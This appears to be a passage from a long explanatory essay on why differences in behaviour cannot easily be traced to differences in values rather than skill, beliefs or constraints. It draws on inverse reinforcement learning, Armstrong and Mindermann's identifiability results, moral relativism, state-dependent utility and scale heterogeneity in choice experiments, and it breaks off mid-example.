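# Confusing differences in skill, beliefs or constraints with differences in values

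## Four reasons why two people may act differently

People and groups who behave differently may want different things, but their behaviour can also differ for other reasons. A patient who skips her pills can seem to care less about her health than one who takes them, and a household that saves nothing can seem to care less about the future than its thrifty neighbours. But the patient may not know what the pills are for, may be unable to pay for them, or may lose track of the doses. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all try to infer values from behaviour, and if they overlook these other causes, they will report a difference in values where there is none or get the size of a real one wrong.

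Losing the queen, the strongest piece in chess, usually loses the game. When a weak player loses it, onlookers don't conclude that the player wanted to, because they know the goal of chess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from choices, uses chess as an example of a task whose reward everyone knows in advance: a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Because the reward is known, a bad move is evidence about how well the person plays.

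Suppose a visitor who has never heard of chess watches the same game. One player keeps giving pieces away. She may be trying to keep them and playing badly, or she may be playing well at the variant of chess where the first to lose everything wins. She might also be a mother letting her son win, or someone with ten seconds left on the clock. Watching more games will help the visitor predict her moves, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even an observer who predicts a player perfectly can't determine her goal without assuming something about how she chooses.

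### Values, skill, beliefs and constraints

Here, *values* means what a person or system wants for its own sake. Economists use the term *preferences*. For example, two diners have the same menu and the same money, and one orders the fish because she likes fish. If she instead orders it only because she thinks fish is good for the heart, she values her health, and her order also depends on her beliefs about fish.

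*Skill* is how well someone turns goals and information into good choices. Two flatmates both want the cheapest phone contract and have the same price list, but one forgets to add the connection fee and picks a more expensive contract. Skill includes how accurately a person perceives things and how far ahead they plan. Planning depth matters a great deal in chess. Jacob, a researcher on a project that modelled people's moves, told MIT News that in their model "being a strong player means planning for longer".

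A *belief* is what someone takes to be true about the situation and the results of each action. Two commuters want to get home, but one takes the bus because he has heard, perhaps wrongly, that the railway line is closed. Skill and belief overlap, since a chess player who overlooks a bishop also has a false belief about the board. To tell them apart, we can look at the information the person had. The bishop was in plain sight, so missing it counts as a failure of skill. A beginner whose brother taught him the wrong rules has a false belief, and may reason from it perfectly well.

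A *constraint* is something in the situation, such as a lack of money, time or options, that rules out a choice or makes it harder, whatever the person wants. Suppose two fathers would both love to see the school play, but one has a work shift he cannot swap. A teacher who notices his empty seat and decides that he cares less is wrong about his *choice set*, the options he had or thought he had.

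### From goals to behaviour and back

A *policy* is the rule that says what an agent does in each situation. An observer who watched a person in every situation she might ever meet would learn her policy and nothing else. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the policy as the result of two hidden parts. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents the person's values. The *planner*, p, turns the reward function into a policy, with all the person's errors and biases, so p(R) = π, where π is the policy. This division is coarser than the division into four reasons, because the planner includes both poor skill and false beliefs. Constraints are part of the description of the world in which the person acts.

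In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a program finds a policy that scores well on it by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Why a driver takes the coast road may hardly matter to a route planner, but it matters to anyone who wants to say what the driver values. She may love the view, have misread the map, think the motorway is closed, or drive a lorry too tall for the motorway bridge.

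To get from choices back to rewards, an IRL program needs an assumption about the planner. The crudest one is that people always choose what is best for them, which would turn the lost queen into a wish. The usual alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, which allows for mistakes and makes the expensive ones rarer:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. Q(a) is the value of that action, meaning its immediate reward plus whatever the person can expect to gain later. Later gains count for less because each is multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of waiting. (Many economists, including Rawat and Rust, write β for the discount factor, but here it is always γ.) The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each action's probability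 is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions.

Suppose a chess player has two possible moves. The safe one has an expected result of 0.2 on the scale from loss to win, and the one that loses the queen has an expected result of −0.8. Because the difference is 1, the odds in favour of the safe move are exp(β). With β = 0 she chooses each move half the time. With β = 1 she loses the queen 27 percent of the time, and with β = 5 less than 1 percent of the time. Doubling both Q values would change these odds exactly as doubling β would, so the choices of someone who cares more about the result can look the same as those of someone who makes fewer mistakes.

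Economists derive practically the same formula from a different assumption. In their models, the person picks the best action every time, and her choices look random only because the analyst cannot see everything she sees, as Rawat and Rust explain. Many IRL researchers would attribute the lost queen to *decision noise*, or random error. An economist using this model would say the player had a reason that the observer missed. Both explanations fit the same moves equally well, but she made a mistake only if the first is right.

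The formula leaves out consistent errors. A beginner who never looks along the long diagonals will repeatedly lose pieces there, and a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will tend to infer that he doesn't mind losing them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which repeated mistakes distorted the inference in this way. Such a mismatch between how a model assumes people choose and how they actually choose is called *misspecification*.

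A program with a better account of bad planning can infer goals more accurately. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes one that observes an agent in a puzzle of doors, keys and gems, where some mistakes are irreversible. In one run, the agent picks up a key that suggests it is after the yellow gem, then doubles back for a second key, and the program correctly switches its guess to the blue gem. In another, the agent short-sightedly unlocks the first door on the way to the blue gem, and the program still settles on blue. However, the program started with a list of the three gems the agent could be after, while the visitor at the chessboard has no list of possible goals.

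### Is dislike of effort a value, and is impatience?

A man drives three hundred metres to the shop. If he drives because he has a bad knee, the knee is a constraint. If he drives just because he hates walking, his dislike looks more like a value, though someone could equally call it a constraint, since it makes walking unpleasant for him.

Mental effort raises the same problem. A chess player who blunders her queen with ten seconds left had no time to think. Another blunders hers with an hour left because calculation bores her, and it isn't obvious whether she plays badly or just as well as she cares to. In *Humans*, Tom Griffiths describes an approach he calls resource rationality, which asks how a rational agent should act when its cognitive resources are limited. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that many apparent biases might turn out to be the best a limited mind could do, once the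 effort of thinking is taken into account. They add that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly are not.

From here on, the time, money and exertion that a task demands count as constraints, and the ability to do it well counts as skill. A difference in dislike of effort counts as a difference in values only if it remains between people who are equally skilled and face the same demands.

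Impatience is harder to classify. A woman who takes $100 today over $110 next month may simply discount the future. With a monthly discount factor γ of 0.9, the later sum is worth $99 to her now. But she might also have rent to pay tonight (a constraint), doubt that the $110 will arrive (a belief), or never have stopped to compare the two (a lack of skill). The standard models keep γ separate from the reward function, so two people with identical rewards can choose differently because one gives the future less weight.

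Suppose the same woman is offered $100 in twelve months or $110 in thirteen, and says she would rather wait for the $110. Twelve months later, she takes the $100 instead. A constant γ cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks the later sum by the same factor for the extra month whether that month is near or far. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the first stretch of waiting steeply and later stretches much less, can produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann class it as a planning bias.

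Here a steady discount factor counts as a value, a reversal of this kind as a failure of planning, urgent need as a constraint, and distrust as a belief. Someone who thinks the woman's real wishes are the ones she has when the money is in front of her would separate values from planning failures differently, and no record of her choices could prove him wrong. The convention is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a mistake or a goal, which observation alone cannot supply. With enough such assumptions, a reward function may become *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would determine it uniquely.

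### An older dispute about moral disagreement

Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about this confusion decades before IRL. Relativists took the variety of moral codes as evidence that societies have different basic values. In *Ethical Relativity?*, published in *Mind* in 1939, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker asked whether the societies were judging the same act. One of his examples, retold in Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (2003), is lending at interest. In biblical times people mostly borrowed out of dire need, and charging them interest was the sin of usury. In a capitalist economy people borrow to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker saw "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation". He concluded that the relation between meaning and value may never vary, in which case people who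 judge an act differently have understood it differently.

The problem with this idea is the word "meaning". Ragsdale uses the idea to trace the dispute over abortion to whether each side believes that the fetus is fully human. But two people can agree on every biological fact and still disagree about whether it is, in which case their different descriptions of the act reflect a difference in values.

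The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a stricter test in *Ethical Relativism* (1967), which calls a disagreement fundamental only if it would remain even if both sides fully agreed about the properties of the thing they were judging. A group that approves of children killing their aged parents may believe that the parents need this for their welfare in the afterlife. It could then hold the same principle about what children owe their parents as a group that is horrified by the practice. Brandt had earlier gone to the Hopi people of the American Southwest to look for a disagreement that differing factual beliefs could not explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* entry, Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual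 belief that would explain this, but his informants did not believe that animals feel no pain or that the birds would be rewarded after death. In 1954 he concluded that the disagreement reflected a "basic difference of attitude".

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later used Duncker's point against Brandt, arguing that if every practice takes its meaning from its own culture, an outsider can never be certain that the two sides are talking about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that careful observation and interviews can still support a confident judgement, and that if they can't, nobody has evidence that the disagreements are merely factual either. That seems right, although Brandt's case depends on the fact that he found no relevant belief, and he may not have asked about the one that mattered. He knew that such cases are hard to establish. Theft may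 not be the same act under two systems of property, and an informant may no longer understand a question if the researcher removes local detail to make it comparable. Even so, Brandt expected societies to agree on matters that affect survival and tolerable social life, and to differ fundamentally on some others.

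## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from skill and beliefs

Brandt could ask the Hopi what they believed, but an observer with only a record of people's behaviour cannot. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much such a record leaves undetermined about their values, which depends on what the observer already knows about how people choose.

### When the observer knows how the person chooses

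Start with an observer who has every advantage. He knows that the woman he is watching follows the Boltzmann formula, so her only mistakes are random ones. He knows β, γ and the effects of every action, and he has watched for so long that he knows the exact probability π(a|s) of each action a in each situation s. If he divides the probabilities of two actions and takes the logarithm, he gets

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = β(Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′))

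So he can work out how much better one action is for her than another. But Q combines immediate and later rewards, and the record doesn't show how much comes from each.

Suppose she decides every morning whether to run or rest, and is fit the next day only if she runs. She may dislike running, which gives her a reward of −3, but like being fit, which gives her 10 a day. Or she may enjoy running, which gives her 6, and not care about fitness. With γ = 0.9, both explanations predict the same behaviour. In the first case, a run gives her −3 today and a fit day tomorrow that is worth 9 to her now, for a net gain of 6. In the second, she gains 6 from the run itself. With β = 0.5, she runs on 95 percent of mornings either way.

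There is a general recipe for producing such alternatives. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward r with

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next situation and E is the average over possible outcomes. For the runner, let h be 10 when she is fit and 0 when she isn't. Running on a fit day originally gave her 10 − 3 = 7, which the recipe changes to 7 + 9 − 10 = 6. Running on an unfit day now gives −3 + 9 − 0 = 6, and resting gives 0 on either kind of day. Under the new rewards she loves running, whereas originally she only put up with it.

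The behaviour stays the same because the added terms cancel. The recipe adds a term today for tomorrow's situation, then takes it away tomorrow. Over her whole future, only −h of the starting situation remains, and she can't change where she starts. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*, and Rawat and Rust trace it to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for this kind of agent the recipe produces every reward function that fits the policy. They also explain why with a simple count. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each situation sum to 1, so the observer learns only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. The runner has two situations and two actions, so there are four unknown rewards, two independent observed probabilities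 and two free numbers, which are the values of h.

One member of this family fits any behaviour whatever. If β = 1, it is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

and for any other β the logarithm has to be divided by β. For the runner, this gives about −0.1 for running and −6.1 for resting, and the difference is again 6. On this account she never looks ahead, and she does what she does because she likes doing it. Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator" and point out that it fits perfectly while differing from the true reward. It is easy to adopt something like it by accident. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly assume that the person is short-sighted.

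Economists had already found this problem in their own models. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), along with Ng and colleagues, with showing that choices don't determine what produced them without further restrictions. Rawat and Rust also treat the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the effects of her actions as unknown. With |S| situations and |A| actions, they count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns against |S|(|A| − 1) observable choice probabilities. For ten situations and three actions, that is 321 unknowns and 20 observable probabilities. The count of unknowns is somewhat too high because it ignores that a person's probabilities for what happens next must add up to 1, but correcting it would still leave 291.

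More recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries them over from finite lists of situations and actions to continuous ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people like the woman who reverses her choice between $100 and $110. For such people, the form of the recipe depends on whether they foresee their own reversals.

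A person who never makes mistakes reveals even less. If the runner ran every morning, the observer would learn that she prefers running but not by how much. Cao and colleagues note that any positive reward for the chosen action and zero for the rest would explain all her choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar result for someone who is still learning and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only her favourite action in each situation. Occasional lapses are useful because, under the Boltzmann formula, their frequency shows how much worse they are for her.

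Someone who only wants to predict tomorrow's run can ignore this ambiguity, as a route planner can. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see little harm in a wrong reward function if a program only has to imitate people. But the wrong function predicts badly when circumstances change. If a company starts selling a pill that keeps people fit without exercise, the woman who dislikes running will cut her runs from 95 percent of mornings to 18 percent, while the woman who enjoys it will run as often as before.

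Despite this ambiguity, each reward function leads to only one policy under the Boltzmann formula, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. So if two people have the same β, γ, beliefs and circumstances but behave differently, they want different things, even if the observer can't tell what those things are. The observer can't conclude this without knowing how well each of them chooses.

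### When the observer doesn't know how well the person chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows a person's entire policy π but not her planner p or her reward function R. The observer looks for pairs (p, R) that are *compatible* with the policy, meaning that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy, every reward function has a compatible planner.

To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function R is. Then p(R) = π for every R.

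So if a chess player would play the same moves whatever she wanted, her moves are compatible with wanting to win, wanting to lose, or wanting to get her knights onto white squares. Further observation can't help, because the observer already knows everything she would ever do. The ambiguity from potential shaping is easier to resolve. If the observer knows how the runner chooses, watching her before and after the pill arrives would show whether she likes running.

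The planner in the proof is absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations *degenerate*. They describe three in detail:

- The *indifferent planner* with a reward of zero for everything. The chess player wants nothing at all and makes her moves anyway.
- The *greedy planner*, which picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The chess player wants to make exactly the moves she makes.
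- The greedy planner with both signs reversed. The chess player hates every move she makes, and she always picks the move she hates most.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also produces an explanation that fits the same behaviour. If a planner p and reward R are compatible with a policy, so are −p and −R, where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. For example, a grandmaster who wants to win and plays brilliantly has the same policy as one who wants to lose but is so bad at pursuing that goal that she plays the same winning moves.

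Someone who wants to help her therefore runs a serious risk. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by *regret*, which is how much lower the helper's policy scores than the best possible policy. Using a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the helper picks, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose that under one reward function the best plan scores 10 and the worst scores 0, and a friend picks a plan that scores 6. His regret is 4. If the chess player wants exactly the opposite, every score changes sign, so the best plan scores 0 and the friend's plan scores −6, a regret of 6. The two regrets add up to 10 for any plan the friend picks, so one of them is always at least 5, half the maximum regret.

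This is a worst case, and a friend who has good reason to think she wants to win needn't worry about it. But the theorem implies that his reason can't have come from her moves alone.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Countless theories can fit the same data, and scientists prefer the simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not eliminate explanations such as the grandmaster who wants to lose.

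Here, the complexity of an explanation means the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy. The indifferent planner consists of the shortest program for the policy and an instruction to follow it whatever the reward. The greedy pair needs a line that awards a point for following the policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds little complexity, because it takes only two minus signs.

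The remaining step is to show that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible explanation would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, with the same detail for every other bias. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail. The greedy planner, for example, makes no mistakes, so there are no biases to describe.

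The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and all its rivals are enormously long. They therefore limit the result to languages in which steps such as reversing a sign add at most some small amount c, which they describe as one "that we feel is intuitively low enough". Nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language, but in practice this is a minor weakness in the argument, since every ordinary programming language can reverse a sign in a few characters.

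Critics have found a bigger gap in the argument. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, so any full description of them must also generate it. The shortest way to describe everything a person would do might be to describe what she wants and how she thinks, then derive her behaviour from the two. In that case the sensible explanation would be the simplest, and the degenerate ones would be the same explanation with a few extra lines. The complexity of human psychology doesn't answer this objection, because human behaviour is complicated too.

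Armstrong replies that the sensible explanation includes a verdict on which actions are mistakes, which the policy lacks. Including these verdicts makes the program longer unless there is a short recipe for getting them from behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long looked for such a recipe without finding one. That is some evidence against the critics, but physicists haven't found a complete set of natural laws either, and few people conclude from this that the simplest laws would be the wrong ones.

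Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the sign reversal. In the standard version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability. If reversing both signs takes five bits, the explanation that the grandmaster wants to lose starts out 32 times less probable than the explanation that she wants to win. Both explanations predict the same moves, so even watching her play for a lifetime would leave the ratio at 32.

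Opposite accounts of what the grandmaster wants call for opposite kinds of help, so the problem matters more here than in physics. The critics reply that physics has the same problem, since anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a law of nature, but both versions of the law make identical predictions and would lead engineers to build the same bridge. Physicists can also run the same laws from different starting conditions, whereas no observer can give a person new values and watch the same planner work on them. An experimenter who pays people for correct answers comes fairly close.

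Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but someone could build new ones by using one pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

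Another objection is that people can say what they value. The grandmaster says she wants to win, and a man on his sofa says he ought to be exercising. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, replies that speech is behaviour too. A dishonest politician's speeches are evidence about what he wants, but nobody should take them literally, and a program that knew only what he would say and do in each situation could not tell his honest statements from his dishonest ones. Asking people is still useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites both Cao and colleagues and Armstrong and Mindermann when it explains the drawbacks of learning goals from demonstrations alone. But learning values from people's answers requires an assumption about how those answers relate to the truth.

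### What people assume about one another

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will settle the rest.

Armstrong gives examples of what these assumptions might be: people are at least weakly rational, they often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen, and anchoring, in a particular experiment, is a bias. In his optimistic scenario, a handful of labelled examples like these would teach a program roughly what a preference is, and it could then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise, because preferences and biases aren't separate kinds of thing in the brain. He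 argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. If paying more for chocolate because it tastes better reflects a preference, a program needs some reason not to treat paying more because of a social security number the same way.

It is unclear how far people agree about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Some biases, such as forgetting to add a connection fee, are easy to recognise, and most observers would classify them the same way. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two observers who disagree about what counts as a mistake can agree on everything two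 groups do and still disagree about whether the groups' values differ.

### When beliefs and values trade places

A person's goals can also be hard to infer when we don't know their beliefs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money. Maybe she wants the money and goes by the odds. Or maybe she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. She reasons perfectly well in both cases, even though the goals are opposites.

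Decision theorists know a general version of this problem. In the standard theory, a person facing uncertainty picks the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate it, she multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of what she would get in that state, and adds up the results:

EU = Σ P(s) × U(s, x)

The same thing can have different utility in different states of the world. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. A person's choices depend on the probability of each state and the utilities in it, but "only their products matter to decisions" (Dreze 2015, *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences*). An observer can therefore multiply the probability of a state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same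 number, and still predict the same choices. He may then have to rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, which doesn't change the predicted choices either.

Suppose Ann and Beth live beside a river that may flood this year. Ann thinks the chance of a flood is 10 percent. An extra pound would be worth 9 to her after a flood, because she would have to replace her furniture, and 1 otherwise. Beth thinks the chance is 90 percent. An extra pound would be worth only 1 to her after a flood, because she would move in with her rich sister, but 9 if the house stays dry, because she would have to pay for a new roof.

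| | Chance of flood | Value of £1 after a flood | Product | Chance of no flood | Value of £1 with no flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Beth | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Each woman is now offered a small bet that pays x pounds if the river floods and costs y pounds if it doesn't. For both, the expected utility of the bet is 0.9x − 0.9y, so both accept whenever x is larger than y. If they have the same β, they will also make the same mistakes equally often. No series of bets on the flood can distinguish them, although they disagree about how likely the flood is and value money differently.

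By the same arithmetic, a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in values. Suppose a third neighbour, Carl, accepts a bet only if x is more than nine times y. An observer who assumes that everyone puts the chance of a flood at 10 percent will conclude that Ann values a pound after a flood nine times as much as a pound without one, while Carl values the two equally. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same with or without a flood will conclude that Ann puts the chance at 50 percent and Carl puts it at 10 percent. The first observer reports a difference in values and the second a difference in beliefs, and both explanations fit every bet.

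The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard one, avoided the problem by assuming that a given consequence is worth the same in every state. With that assumption, a person's choices determine her probabilities uniquely, but those probabilities depend on what counts as the same consequence. Suppose a loaf of bread costs £1 in normal times and £3 after a flood. If a pound is worth the same in both states, Ann's bets imply that she puts the chance of a flood at 50 percent. If a loaf is worth the same in both states, a pound is worth only a third as much after a flood, and the same bets imply 75 percent.

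Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, trace a related difficulty, which Savage had noticed, to this freedom in choosing which options to treat as constant. They also prove that the ambiguity disappears if people can rank imaginary options in which a separate experiment decides both the prize and the state of the world. Ann, for instance, would have to rank a lottery that gives her either £100 and a flood or £200 and no flood against other options. She can do this, but no bookmaker can offer her that lottery, because he can't control whether the river floods.

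The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. It rejects the view, which some theorists might hold, that there is no real difference between Ann and Beth if they would make all the same choices. In the flood example, a reliable forecast that the river will stay dry would shock Beth and hardly surprise Ann, which supports the paper's argument.

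Economists who study sequences of choices usually avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is least safe where people's information differs. A patient who refuses an operation may think it will probably fail, or he may dread the months in bed even if it succeeds. If he is wrong about the odds, his doctor can correct him and he may change his mind, but she has no error to correct if he understands the odds and dreads the recovery.

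## How noise, false beliefs and hidden limits imitate different values

Many people who study choices only need to compare what people value, not describe it in full. For example, a hospital manager may only want to know whether patients and their carers weigh a treatment's side effects differently. The comparison would be easier if whatever the manager can't know about one group were the same for the other, because it would then cancel out.

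If two people choose in the same known way, a difference in their behaviour shows that they want different things, but not how their values differ. If the runner's neighbour runs on only half of all mornings, she may dislike running more (−9 instead of −3) or care less about being fit (3.3 a day instead of 10). Potential shaping can change each woman's rewards separately, so subtracting one set from the other doesn't remove the ambiguity.

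A second person is more useful if the observer already knows that both want the same things. Cao and colleagues proved, for a class of models with quadratic rewards, that the behavior of two agents who share a reward function but discount the future differently reveals that function up to a constant. Suppose the runner has a twin with the same tastes and a γ of 0.5. The twin will run on 73 percent of mornings if both dislike running but like being fit, and on 95 percent if both enjoy running. But this inference assumes that the twins share their values, and a comparison of groups is meant to find out whether the groups do.

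If the two people may also have different planners, meaning different ways of choosing, comparing their behaviour can't by itself show whether their values differ. Any reward function fits any policy with the right planner, so an observer can explain the behaviour by giving both people the same reward function and different planners, or by giving them opposite reward functions. Ordinary differences in noise, beliefs and options cause the same confusion, even without planners as strange as those in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

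### Noise looks like indifference

Two groups choose between options A and B, and A is worth 1 unit more than B to everyone. The first group chooses carefully, with β = 2. The second is tired or distracted, with β = 0.5. The odds in favour of A are exp(β), so the first group picks A 88 percent of the time and the second 62 percent. An analyst who doesn't know how consistent the groups are sets β to 1 for both and works backwards to the gain:

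log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 and log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5

Both groups care equally about getting A, but the second now seems to care a quarter as much as the first. A larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figures.

The same thing happens when options have several features, because the analyst can estimate only the product of β and each feature's weight from people's choices. Suppose that everyone in both groups gives an extra month of life a weight of 2 and every $1,000 of cost a weight of −1. The analyst will estimate weights of 4 and −2 for the first group, and 1 and −0.5 for the second. The first group's estimates are four times as large, but both groups would pay $2,000 for an extra month, because β cancels out of the ratio of two weights within a group.

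Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in competitive games. In simulations, they had their program assume that the overall size of the rewards was anywhere from a tenth to ten times its true value. The program's estimate of the players' randomness was wrong in proportion, but it still recovered the relative importance of the features well. Analysts who forget that the overall size is arbitrary can misread their results. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, give examples of published papers that made this mistake.

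In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, who study consumer choice, proposed a way to test whether two groups value features differently when one group's choices may be noisier than the other's. The analyst first estimates each group's weights separately. She then fits a single set of weights to both groups, but multiplies all of one group's weights by the same factor λ, trying many values to find the one that fits best. If the shared weights fit almost as well as the separate ones, she has no good evidence that the groups value the features differently. She can then test whether λ differs from 1, which would mean that one group chooses more consistently.

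*Taste or Scale?* (2026) applies this test to 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated carers choosing between cancer treatments. The two groups had the same weights but different amounts of noise, and the test correctly found no significant difference in weights and a very clear one in consistency. However, the estimated value of an extra month of life, which is a ratio of two estimated weights, differed by about $8,000 between the groups. The true difference was zero, but the estimated difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Taking ratios removes the distortion from unequal noise, but a ratio of two uncertain estimates can itself be very uncertain.

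Few researchers check whether one group's choices are noisier than another's. A systematic review, *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments*, covers 278 studies that compared groups' preferences by asking people to choose between described options. Only 20 tested whether the groups differed in consistency, and 13 of those found that they did. The proportion could be lower in the other studies, because researchers may be more likely to run the test when they already suspect a difference.

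Sociologists face the same problem with any yes-or-no outcome. In the standard model for such outcomes, each coefficient is the true effect divided by the spread of whatever the analyst left out. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, analysed the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In a standard analysis, each additional published article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8 percent and a woman's by about 4 percent. This gap could appear even if departments valued men's and women's articles equally, because all the women's coefficients would shrink if unmeasured factors varied more among the women.

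Allison advises looking first at the ratios between the two groups' coefficients. If one group's are consistently smaller, unequal spread may be the reason. All five of the women's coefficients were smaller than the men's, by 14 to 75 percent. When Allison let the spread differ between the sexes, he could no longer reject the hypothesis that every factor had the same effect for men and women (p = 0.13). The gap for articles also lost its statistical significance, but it shrank by only about a quarter. So unequal spread could explain the gap, but the data don't show that it does, and Allison warns against drawing conclusions about promotions from such a simplified analysis.

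His test also can't detect a difference in values that scales every factor equally. If every factor really mattered 40 percent less for women, the whole difference would show up as a difference in spread, however large the sample. Similarly, patients who care half as much as their carers about every feature of a treatment look exactly like patients who care just as much but choose half as consistently.

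Ratios can also mislead if people answer some questions more carefully than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of training AI models on people's judgements, notes that the same person may judge some types of prompt much more reliably than others. If patients compare costs carefully but guess when the options differ in survival rates, β no longer cancels, and they will seem to care less about survival relative to money than they actually do.

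Noise can also look like disagreement within a group. If 100 people split evenly between A and B, everyone may be choosing at random, or half may firmly prefer A and half B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one anonymous answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but that asking each person twice can. People who choose at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while those with firm preferences give the same answer both times. The method works only if people don't just remember and repeat their first answer.

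Asking the same question repeatedly can show that a disagreement lasts, but the disagreement may still come from different beliefs. Repetition also wouldn't correct the analyst's original mistake, because it can't separate β from the gain.

### False beliefs look like different tastes

Nina and Omar can each take a sure reward worth 4, or try for a prize worth 10 and get nothing if they fail. Each reward is worth as much to Nina as to Omar. Nina thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning, so trying is worth 6 to her. Omar thinks his chance is 30 percent, so trying is worth 3 to him. With β = 1, Nina tries for the prize 88 percent of the time and Omar 27 percent.

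Suppose an analyst who knows β credits Omar with Nina's belief. Omar's choices show that trying is worth 3 to him, and if he thought his chance was 60 percent, the prize would have to be worth 5:

0.6 × 5 = 3

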